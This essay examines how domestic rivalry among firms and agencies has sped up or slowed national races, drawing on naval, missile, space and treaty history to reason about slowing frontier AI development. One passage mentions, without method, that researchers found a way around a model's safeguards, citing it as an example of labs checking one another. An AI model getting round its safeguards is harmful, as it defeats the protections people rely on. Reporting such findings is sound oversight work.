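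The argument against racing is strong if its assumptions hold, but Katzke and Futerman do not argue that they do. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, a rival has less reason to attack, and a government has less reason to start a crash project. Katzke and Futerman also treat each country as a rational actor when they discuss war, and consider what happens inside it only when they discuss who would hold power.

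Warnings that a government AI project would alarm other countries apply less to a project meant to slow AI development, provided those countries can tell that this is its purpose. The same data centres and researchers could be used to slow down or to race. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify a ban on superintelligence projects because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is more plausible for a separate government project than for today's labs, which sell the same models they use in their own research.

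In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought concluded that merging Western labs into one project would end the racing among them but have an unclear effect on the race with China. A larger lead might give the project room to slow down, but the labs' combined resources might make it faster and provoke China to speed up too. They were also unsure whether merging would improve security, because a bigger project would attract more determined attacks, and a government could help several labs improve their security without merging them. They leaned against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power.

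Several labs can also check one another. In June, for example, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. A national project could hire its own critics, but they would work for the organisation they were criticising, and secrecy might keep their warnings from the public. Customers could no longer switch to a rival lab, and researchers who disagreed with the project could not leave to join one.

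A national project could easily promise to slow down, since nobody else in the country would have to carry out the promise. But the promise would be easy to break, because a president could halt the project with one order and restart it with another, which could be secret.

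## When did rivalry among firms and agencies drive a national race?

Most models of racing labs predict that domestic competition speeds up a national race, but the historical record is less consistent. Rival arms firms helped enlarge the British and German navies before 1914, and rival armed services gave the United States two very similar missiles in the 1950s. In the 1960s, though, rivalry among rocket designers contributed to the Soviet Union's defeat in the race to the Moon. These cases can be compared by who competed inside the country, what they wanted, how their rivalry changed the pace or safety of the work, and whether the government could have stopped it.

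### Battleships before 1914

Between 1898 and 1912 Germany passed five laws to build a navy that could challenge Britain's. From 1906 both countries measured their strength in dreadnoughts, a new type of large battleship armed mainly with heavy guns.

The guns and their mountings took longer to make than the hull, and British firms competed for the work. In April 1909 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that the navy had so far bought its 12-inch mountings from only two firms, Elswick and Vickers, according to Hansard (1909), the parliamentary record. The Coventry Ordnance Works wanted to be the third. Grace's Guide lists the shipbuilders Cammell Laird, Fairfield and John Brown as Coventry's owners, and records large investments in equipment for naval guns. That July an MP complained that Coventry still had no orders for heavy mountings and that "much valuable plant has been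 idle".

In Germany, yards such as Schichau and Blohm und Voss competed to build ships, while Krupp dominated the supply of guns and armour. Navy leagues in both countries campaigned for bigger fleets, and Krupp helped to fund the German league when it began in 1898. By 1914 the German league had about a million members, including those who belonged through other clubs, so enthusiasm for battleships extended far beyond the people who built them.

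Coventry's managing director, H. H. Mulliner, warned the Admiralty in May 1906 that Krupp was greatly expanding its works. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the Admiralty had known this since 1905 and doubted Mulliner's motives. The office of the admiral responsible for equipping ships wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

The scare came in the winter of 1908–09. Germany had promised contracts for two large warships months before the official date of April 1, 1909, and British naval chiefs concluded that it was secretly building faster. They had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain, but now feared it would have 17 or even 21. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. After months of argument in the cabinet and a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", it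 ordered eight more. Germany had only 10 in the spring of 1912.

Historians disagree about how far arms firms were to blame. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* holds that Mulliner's false claims set off massive naval spending and helped create the suspicion that led to war. Mulliner himself said that his meetings with ministers in February 1909 had persuaded the government to accept his conclusions, according to the Gisborne Times (1909).

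The dates count against his account. Seligmann found that the first warnings that Germany was ordering ships early came from Britain's naval attachés in Berlin, and that the admirals who ran the navy had vouched for the warnings in writing by January 15. The warnings were also partly true, since Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted in March that he had promised the contracts early. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships ordered early would be finished early.

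The arms industry is still open to suspicion, because some of the best confirmation came from Trevor Dawson of Vickers. In late February Dawson crossed the ice at Danzig to look into the Schichau yard, and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour, for the second half of 1909, about as much as Britain's main arms firms together used in a year. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he was a former naval officer, but Vickers had as much to gain from a scare as Coventry did. The German arms firm Erhardt also added to the alarm in December 1908, when its representative told a British officer that Krupp was preparing for Germany to match the British navy by surprise.

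Other historians suspect the Admiralty more than the firms. Seligmann quotes Nicholas Lambert's view that the Admiralty exploited public fears of Germany "for political and budgetary advantage". Seligmann replies that McKenna had built his career on cutting military spending and risked it by asking for eight ships, and that the navy still described the early orders as fact in internal documents in 1913. *Armaments Firms, the State* describes an increasingly close collaboration between the Admiralty and the big arms firms, which makes it harder to separate their influence. The firms seem to have amplified a scare they did not start and profited from it. Hansard records that Coventry received a conditional order for mountings on August 20, 1909.

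German commercial rivalry also produced some of the evidence that frightened Britain. Tirpitz said he had promised the contracts early to get a better price, and that Schichau had begun work early to avoid laying off its workers. A departing British attaché later recalled telling London much the same in August 1908. British naval chiefs who thought of Germany as a single player saw a secret national plan. They also overlooked that a lack of competition was slowing Germany down. The one group that made nearly all the navy's armour often delivered late, and the navy had no other supplier. German yards took 36 to 40 months to finish a large warship, while British intelligence thought they could do it in little more than two years.

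Both governments were the customers, so they could have stopped buying. But in Britain, McKenna and the admirals threatened to resign if the cabinet refused their demands. David Lloyd George, who as chancellor had to find the money, dismissed the intelligence as "contractors' gossip" but eventually gave way. A government cannot slow AI labs down just by refusing to buy from them, because the labs raise money from private investors and sell to the public.

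### Thor and Jupiter

In November 1955 the US Defense Department approved two missiles with a range of 1,500 nautical miles. The Air Force would build Thor, while the Army and Navy would build Jupiter. Each service wanted a part in delivering nuclear weapons, which was becoming the military's most important job.

The Navy soon left the Jupiter programme to develop Polaris, a missile better suited to ships. In November 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson gave the Air Force control of all land-based missiles of Jupiter's range. The Army carried on with Jupiter even though, according to a *History* of the programme, it "was developing a missile that it could not employ".

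In August 1957 Wilson ordered a three-man committee to combine the two missiles into one. Two of its members, Time reported, were the generals in charge of the rival projects. Air Force supporters meanwhile accused the Army of "outright fabrications" about its successes, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Missile Programme*. The committee was still deliberating when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on October 4. Six days later President Eisenhower approved both missiles.

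Rivalry between companies also affected the schedule. GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit for Congress, reports that the Air Force asked three contractors how soon they could fly a missile. One proposed more ground testing first, and the evaluators called its approach "conservative". The evaluators thought all three companies' dates were probably too optimistic, but the Air Force still brought the first flight forward by seven months.

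To test the Thor missile more safely, the Air Force needed stands that could hold down a complete missile while its engine fired. The stands were ten months late, partly because the Air Force and the contractor argued over who would pay for $252,530 of equipment. The Air Force therefore began flying Thors 16 months before it had completed a full-length ground test of an assembled missile. Before most launches it ran only test firings of 12.5 seconds or less, whereas the Army tested every Jupiter for about 25 to 30 seconds before flying it.

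| Result of launches up to May 1958 | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed its powered flight | 4 | 4 |
| Stopped early | 3 | 2 |
| Broke up or exploded in flight | 1 | 2 |
| Destroyed by the safety officer | 2 | 0 |
| Exploded on the launch stand | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 8 |

These numbers are small, and GAO accepted that it could not blame particular Thor failures on the lack of ground tests. The safety officer destroyed one Thor because of a faulty reading on the range's own equipment. But the two programmes also responded differently to a known fault. When the fuel pumps began to fail, the Army stopped flying Jupiters for about three months to fix them. The Air Force kept flying Thors and had two more pump failures before it recalled the rest for repair.

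Rushing the Thor missile program did not make testing finish sooner. The contractor had planned 47 launches by June 1958 for $6.5 million, but by then it had made 16 and spent $9.6 million, and testing ended a year and a half late. Still, the Air Force had chosen to accept more failures in return for an early demonstration, and it began sending Thors to Britain in September 1958.

The audit does not show that competition with the Army caused the Air Force's haste. Fear of the Soviet Union also pushed the programme forward, and the Army had the advantage of an existing test stand. Jupiter shows that an organisation can test carefully while a domestic rival cuts corners, at least when the government is paying for both. The evidence that rivalry increased the number of missile programmes is stronger than the evidence that it sped up either one. Wilson had the authority to cancel one, and might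 have done so if Sputnik had been launched a few months later.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also made Americans fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how the official estimates shrank.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could have 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
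| February 1960 | Would probably have 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service at that time |

Even the last estimate was too high. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles. The United States had put its first into service in September 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union did.

The services' estimates of Soviet missile numbers matched their interests. The Air Force, which would operate America's long-range missiles, often gave higher numbers than the CIA, and the Army gave lower ones. In an interview with The Real News Network, the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg recalled that the Army and Navy expected only "a few" Soviet missiles, and that people around the Air Force thought this almost treasonable.

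Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that most of the Air Force officers sincerely believed their figures. They thought a sensible great power would build a large missile force. He also remembered the agencies largely agreeing in 1957 and dividing only around the end of 1959, as evidence of mass deployment failed to appear. If the agencies' interests alone had determined their estimates, they should have disagreed from the start. Those interests may have affected how quickly each service changed its mind, and Stoertz thought the Air Force took too long. The Army also had a motive for its low estimates, but they were closer to the truth.

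Thomas Lanphier played a role like Mulliner's in the missile gap debate. He worked for General Dynamics, which made America's Atlas missile. He and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, told the director of the CIA that his analysts were keeping evidence of Soviet missile tests from him. The agency investigated and found no such tests. Lanphier had a commercial interest, but Stoertz thought that he too believed what he was saying.

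Politicians also stood to gain from the supposed missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that high estimates of Soviet missile numbers helped both the Air Force and the Democrats, though it doubts that anyone can establish their motives. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped both groups by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Tirpitz, by contrast, had denied that Germany was speeding up its shipbuilding, but the British had not believed him.

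Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but could not disprove it. American spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, so failing to find missiles did not show that there were none. He could refuse to pay for more missiles, but without good information he struggled to refute the people who wanted them. The argument subsided in 1961, when satellites photographed much larger areas.

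### The Soviet Moon programme

Several design bureaus competed for projects within the Soviet space programme, though to outsiders it looked like a single national effort. Each bureau was a state organisation under a powerful chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau had built the rocket that launched Sputnik and, in April 1961, the first person in space. Vladimir Chelomei, who had made his name with naval missiles and employed Khrushchev's son, wanted to move into space. Mikhail Yangel designed military missiles in Ukraine and proposed a heavy rocket of his own. The designer whose rocket the leadership chose would gain factories, staff and future missions.

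Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961. Soviet leaders did not do the same until August 1964, and then they divided the work. Korolev was to land a cosmonaut on the Moon with a giant rocket called the N1. Chelomei was to use a different rocket and spacecraft to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. The leaders did not choose Yangel's heavy rocket, but his bureau later supplied the lunar lander's engines. The division resembled the logrolling that Snyder described.

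Chelomei lost his patron when Khrushchev fell from power that October. A year later the government gave the flight around the Moon to a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau, to be launched on Chelomei's rocket. An uncrewed version went around the Moon and returned in September 1968, but no cosmonaut ever made the trip. Apollo 8 carried three Americans into lunar orbit that December.

Korolev also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko wanted the N1 to use fuels that could be stored at ordinary temperatures and that ignited on contact. Korolev thought them too poisonous for a rocket carrying people, and preferred kerosene and liquid oxygen. Neither gave way, so Glushko supplied engines for Chelomei's rocket, and Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau mostly made aircraft engines.

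Kuznetsov's engines were efficient but small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, while the first stage of America's Saturn V needed five larger ones. Each engine could fire only once, so engineers tested two from every batch of six and installed the other four untested. To save time and money, they never built a stand on which to fire the whole first stage, so the N1, like the early Thors, had its most important test in flight.

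All four N1 launches failed before the first stage finished burning. The first was in February 1969. In the second, on July 3, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The others failed in June 1971 and November 1972. In 1974 Glushko took charge of the bureau once led by his old rival Korolev, who had died in 1966, and stopped work on the N1.

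Rivalry was only one reason for the failure. The Soviet Union started three years late, and its armed forces saw little use for a Moon rocket. It had spent about 3.6 billion roubles on the N1 and its lunar spacecraft by the start of 1973, while Apollo cost the United States about $25 billion. Official exchange rates are a poor guide to what those roubles bought, but Soviet designers constantly complained of shortages. Even a united programme might have lost, and Glushko's engines might not have saved the N1, since he had no proven engine as large as the Saturn V's. The clearest harm from rivalry was that Glushko, the country's most experienced engine designer, did not work on the N1, its most difficult rocket.

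The Soviet state did not act as a single player, even though its leadership had more formal power to end the rivalry than Washington or London did. The leadership owned every factory and could have chosen one designer in 1961. It repeatedly compromised instead, because the designers had patrons in the party and the military, and officials depended on them for technical advice.

### Why did rivalry speed up two races and slow the third?

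The cases differed in whether competitors could enlarge the total budget. British arms firms and the American services could appeal to newspapers and legislators, and the resulting public alarm brought money for almost everyone. Britain built eight ships after a dispute over whether to build four or six, and Eisenhower approved both missiles. Soviet designers worked in secret and lobbied the same few officials, so one bureau's gain was more often another's loss. Similarly, in Münster's model, fighting within a group weakens it against other groups only if its resources are limited.

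Secrecy also made it easier for firms and agencies to exaggerate the threat. German shipyards and Soviet missile bases were hard to observe, which allowed alarming guesses about them. Apollo was public, so Soviet designers had less need to invent an American lead when they warned about one.

The work also differed. Ten yards can each add a battleship to the fleet, but two half-finished Moon rockets are worth much less than one that works. Thor and Jupiter were small enough for America to afford both, and their programs avoided a dispute like Korolev's with Glushko because Rocketdyne made the engines for both.

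The Soviet missile program suggests that these differences mattered more than anything peculiar to the Soviet system. Chelomei and Yangel also competed to build intercontinental missiles, and in the 1970s the government deployed designs from both bureaus. Their rivalry produced more weapons, as competition had in America. The United States had concentrated its efforts before the Moon race began in earnest. In 1960 it moved the Army team behind the Jupiter missile to NASA, the civilian space agency, where the team developed the Saturn V.

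AI has features of both patterns. American labs can use fear of China to attract investment and political support, so competition between them may expand the whole industry, as it did for the shipbuilders. China's labs have to share a limited supply of advanced chips. If the next big advance needs more chips than any one lab can gather, dividing them among ten labs could slow China down, as dividing resources slowed the Soviet bureaus. The Soviet comparison is weaker for labs that publish their models, because their rivals can build on the results, whereas Korolev could not copy an engine that Glushko had declined to build.

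## When did competing industries accept international limits?

Competing firms and agencies helped drive the races for battleships and missiles, but some competing industries have accepted international limits. Governments agreed to limit battleships in 1922 and ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, and an agreement to inspect chemical plants took effect in 1997. A similar plan to inspect biological facilities collapsed in 2001.

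### Battleships after the First World War

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships larger than any that had fought in the First World War. A few private shipyards and gunmakers in each country shared the work with government yards. Orders for merchant ships were falling, so the firms badly needed the naval contracts.

Competing industries accepted limits on warships in 1922, when their governments wanted to save money. In May 1921 the US Senate had voted 74 to 0 to seek naval cuts with Britain and Japan. The resulting treaty, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), also included France and Italy, and limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers.

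| Country | Capital ship limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 3 |
| France | 175,000 tons | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 1.67 |

According to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), the United States had to give up 15 existing battleships and 13 capital ships under construction, though it turned two of the unfinished ships into aircraft carriers. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers that it had ordered only months earlier. John Brown and Fairfield, two of the owners of the Coventry Ordnance Works, each lost one of these orders.

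The treaty also began what the naval history site Navy General Board calls a ten-year "holiday" from building capital ships. Armstrong and Cammell Laird built the two battleships Britain was still allowed, but other British yards had none to bid for until the 1930s. Vickers and Armstrong, which had dominated the market for heavy gun mountings, merged their arms and shipbuilding businesses in 1927. The slump in merchant shipping also hurt the yards.

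Shipbuilders could do little about the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, because their own governments were their only customers at home and the treaty also barred them from building oversized warships for other countries. Governments told one another when they began and finished each capital ship, but nobody inspected the yards. These reports were enough for counting battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but were less reliable for checking a ship's size. Italy, for example, built cruisers more than a thousand tons over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

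Competition moved to the types of ship that the treaty had not capped. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies soon began building cruisers as large as the rules allowed. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to close this gap. Three American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend and work against an agreement, and the arrangement became public when he sued them for more money. Britain and America disagreed so strongly about cruisers that the talks might have failed even without him. A 1930 treaty limited these smaller ships, but Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

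### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, had about half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont first argued for delaying regulation until the science was clearer. In 1980 the company helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to resist new American rules.

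American producers had already been hurt when their country regulated alone. In the 1970s the United States banned most CFC spray cans while most of Europe did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American firms lost 20% of the world market as a result. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, concluded that the US would impose strict rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits.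 DuPont then announced its support for a treaty to limit worldwide emissions, arguing that only joint action by many countries would be effective.

An invented example shows why fear of regulation at home can make a firm support a treaty. Suppose an American producer earns 10 with no rules, 7 if every country has the same rules and 4 if only America has them. The firm would prefer no rules, but if there is more than a 50% chance that America will otherwise regulate alone, it does better with a treaty. If new products would let it earn 9 under worldwide rules, that threshold falls to about 17%.

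DuPont said that it could introduce substitutes for CFCs in about five years if customers had a reason to buy them. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would switch without regulation. But CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and some manufacturers told an EPA panel that they would accept the extra cost. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a chance to replace a barely profitable product with more lucrative ones that few rivals could make.

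European producers, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst, suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. These producers had close ties to their governments. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who led the American delegation, recalls that it came across an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

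Much of the dispute was about who would lose sales. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so under that limit they could have kept supplying their own customers by cutting exports, leaving other countries short. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

Robert Reinstein, an American trade negotiator, told ADST, an oral history project, how he and a European official found a compromise over dinner. The treaty would limit both production and consumption, but let companies close some factories and shift production to others. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to. Reinstein then had to push the deal through in Washington over the EPA's objections.

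The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it threatened to restrict products containing CFCs. Without these measures, Reinstein explained, a country such as South Korea could have sold refrigerators made with cheap CFCs to countries whose own manufacturers had to use expensive substitutes.

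Governments monitored compliance with the Montreal Protocol by reporting their national production, imports and exports of CFCs. A few large companies made most CFCs, and American producers already had a system for reporting their output, so the treaty did not need inspectors inside factories.

The limits soon became much stricter. In March 1988 a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. They also created a fund to help poorer countries, a side payment that made it easier for those countries to join the treaty. Every country eventually ratified it, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

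DuPont supported the treaty but could not control what followed, and it gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them altogether, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the industry's windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Why the chemical industry helped to design inspections

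The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons. Ordinary chemical plants can make some of the ingredients, so inspectors also need to visit private companies. American firms worried that inspectors might learn their trade secrets.

Fred Webber, head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that the industry had started with many of the same concerns as opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, he said companies had helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and had tested them repeatedly. His association's 193 members had more than 90% of America's capacity for making basic chemicals. The treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

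This work led to managed access, in which inspectors and the host country negotiate what the inspectors may see. The country can protect confidential information but must try to answer the inspectors' questions some other way. For example, a plant might cover a control panel and offer a sample or a document instead.

American chemical firms had several reasons to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections. They did not sell chemical weapons, so the ban took away no business. Their main foreign competitors would face the same inspections. The treaty was also due to take effect in April 1997 even if the United States stayed out, and American exporters would then face its restrictions on trade with non-members. Supporters of ratification estimated that those restrictions put about $600 million in annual sales at risk.

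Some opponents still claimed to be defending business. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty a burden on companies and suggested that the industry's support might be partly due to the prospect of selling more chemicals to countries such as Iran. In a Senate debate published by govinfo, one supporter was surprised that outsiders were raising concerns on the industry's behalf when the industry itself wanted the treaty.

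The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and the treaty took effect five days later. Inspectors regularly visit chemical plants and have checked the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. The United States finished destroying the last of these in 2023. The treaty has not ended chemical warfare, though. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons after joining.

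### Why a similar plan failed for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 negotiators began writing a protocol to add one. Their final draft included declarations by relevant facilities, random visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

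The American drug industry supported parts of a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (2000), by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, sets out what an industry association and a group of arms control scientists could agree on. Both supported declarations, investigations of suspected violations, and managed access. But the industry opposed routine visits, which the scientists considered essential. It thought the visits would do too little good to justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

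A single strain of bacteria can be a drug company's most valuable secret. A 1999 bill in Congress noted that one strain could represent a large part of a company's investment. The industry also had a bad experience in 1994, when the State Department arranged a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana and handled it poorly.

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol on biological weapons, even with changes. He argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that inspections modelled on the chemical treaty would not work for biology. The ingredients for chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so making them takes recognisable equipment at a limited number of plants. Biological work that could contribute to weapons might take place at thousands or tens of thousands of sites in the United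 States alone, and those sites keep changing. Inspectors could visit only a few, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

Mahley said the draft would put business secrets and national security information at risk. The United States had the largest declared biodefence research programme and did not want to expose that work.

In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that drug companies had caused the decision, pointing out that Washington had considered the convention impossible to verify since 1991. He acknowledged that costs to the industry were part of the assessment. The industry may also have contributed indirectly by demanding limits on what inspectors could see, which gave officials more reason to doubt that inspections would catch violators.

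In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Every country had to agree, and Russia wanted definitions that might have protected an illegal weapons programme. Iran, China and others wanted to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. American agencies also disagreed about how ambitious the protocol should be, which made it harder for Washington to lead. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had a reason to spread the blame. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) call the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The convention still has no inspection system.

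### What made limits easier to accept?

The table compares the four cases on features that might explain why firms accepted limits or resisted them.

| | Battleships | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few large ones in each country | Fewer than six major producers, but many users | About 2,000 in America | Thousands of relevant American sites, at least |
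| Substitutes | Cruisers and merchant ships, but too few orders | New chemicals within about five years | None needed, since firms did not sell the weapons | None needed, for the same reason |
| Rules for foreign competitors | Same treaty, with lower limits for some countries | Same limits for industrialised countries, and trade measures against outsiders | Same inspections, and trade measures against outsiders | Same inspections, but little chance of catching cheats |
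| Cost of inspection to secrecy | None, as there were no inspections | Low, because governments reported totals | Moderate, with managed access | High, according to the industry and Washington |
| Domestic law in view | Congress was pressing for cuts | EPA rules, with a court deadline | America was already destroying its own weapons by law | No law requiring similar inspections |

Limits were easier to monitor when they covered few firms, but the chemical treaty covered thousands, so a small number was not essential. Having no weapons business to lose was not enough to make firms accept limits, because drug companies had none to lose either. The clearest difference between the chemical and biological cases was how well inspections could detect cheating and what secrets they might reveal. Firms and governments were more willing to give up some secrecy when they thought inspections could catch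 cheats.

### Did industry consent make the difference?

Governments cancelled the naval contracts without needing the yards' consent, which counts against explaining these outcomes by whether the affected firms agreed to the treaties. In the biological case, partial consent from firms was not enough, because governments can have their own reasons to refuse.

The Montreal Protocol is harder to judge. The Alliance accepted international limits in September 1986. The State Department set America's negotiating goals two months later, according to the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* (2024), a digitised folder of White House papers from the 1980s. Those goals included eventual cuts of up to 95%. Judging by these dates alone, the industry seems to have led the government.

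But Congress had given the EPA power to regulate CFCs in 1977, and environmentalists had sued to make the agency use it. In May 1987 the EPA's head planned to tell senators that America would consider acting alone if the talks failed. The industry had also agreed to less than the treaty required. When governments reached their deal, a DuPont spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that there was no need for treaty-imposed cutbacks. DuPont supported the treaty anyway, because it preferred a 50% cut everywhere to faster cuts in America alone.

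Government pressure therefore explains why the industry agreed to negotiate and why the cuts went further than it wanted. The industry's cooperation helps explain why the cuts worked, since governments had no plans to develop substitutes themselves. Governments had negotiated and signed the chemical weapons treaty before the Senate vote, but companies had helped make its inspections workable. Their support may also have mattered in the Senate, where the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had switched their votes.

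### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and hard to hide. Labs could also respond to a limit as navies did, by shifting to whatever it still allowed. If governments limited only the largest training runs, for example, labs might put more computing power into improving existing models or finding more efficient training methods. The naval treaty is a poor guide to enforcement, though, because governments cannot stop AI labs by cancelling their own orders, as they could with warships.

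Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has a few leading firms that fear being regulated at home while their foreign rivals are not. American labs face state safety laws and several proposals in Congress. If they expected strict American limits, they would have more reason to want China's labs to face the same ones. But unlike DuPont, labs have no obvious substitute product that would make a slowdown profitable. They could sell more access to their existing models, but a lab hoping to win a huge prize from more advanced AI might not be satisfied with that.

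Trade measures might also have less effect on AI than they did on CFCs. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing export markets in return for slightly cheaper refrigerators, but a country might accept the loss of trade if it thought more advanced AI would bring lasting military dominance.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that AI labs could help design inspections that protect their secrets, perhaps building on the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators. But chemical companies accepted checks on something they did not sell, while a slowdown would restrict AI labs' main work.

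The failed biological protocol suggests that secrecy could also obstruct limits on AI. A new training method, like a strain of bacteria, can be very valuable and easy to steal, and governments may refuse inspections that could expose their own military work. AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because the largest models are currently trained at far fewer sites than biological research uses. That advantage would shrink if better methods let labs train dangerous models with much less computing power.

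## What would make an agreement between rival groups of labs hold?

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise to slow AI research. An agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. Economists have studied this problem mostly for pollution treaties, and most of their models treat each country as one player.

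### Why large agreements tend to fall apart

Much of this work builds on *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). To hold, an agreement must be internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five countries. A country that cuts pollution loses 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country would cut alone, because it would lose 1 overall. Treaty members decide together whether to cut, and outsiders never cut.

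| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

Only the treaty with two members is stable. If one of them left, the other would stop cutting, and both would get 0. A third country stays out because it gets 6 as an outsider and would get 5 as a member. The treaty with five members is worth 55 in total, but any member could get 12 instead of 11 by leaving, since the other four would keep cutting.

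If cutting cost 14 instead of 4, all five countries would join. If one left, the other four would lose 2 each by continuing to cut, so they would stop, which gives every country a reason to stay. But the five would gain only 5 in total from the treaty. Barrett concludes that a large number of countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. Eichner and Pethig (2013) say in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* that a self-enforcing agreement has at most three members in the basic model of pollution treaties.

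The exception in Barrett's model is a game with two players, who can always sustain full cooperation because neither can leave and still benefit from the other's restraint. This is encouraging if the players are the US and Chinese governments, but less so if they are ten labs that each choose whether to join, because only two of the ten would join with the payoffs in the table.

Barrett applies the theory only to states, because courts can enforce a legal contract between firms. This suggests an approach to AI that he does not discuss, in which the two governments would make the agreement with each other and each would use its own law to bind its labs.

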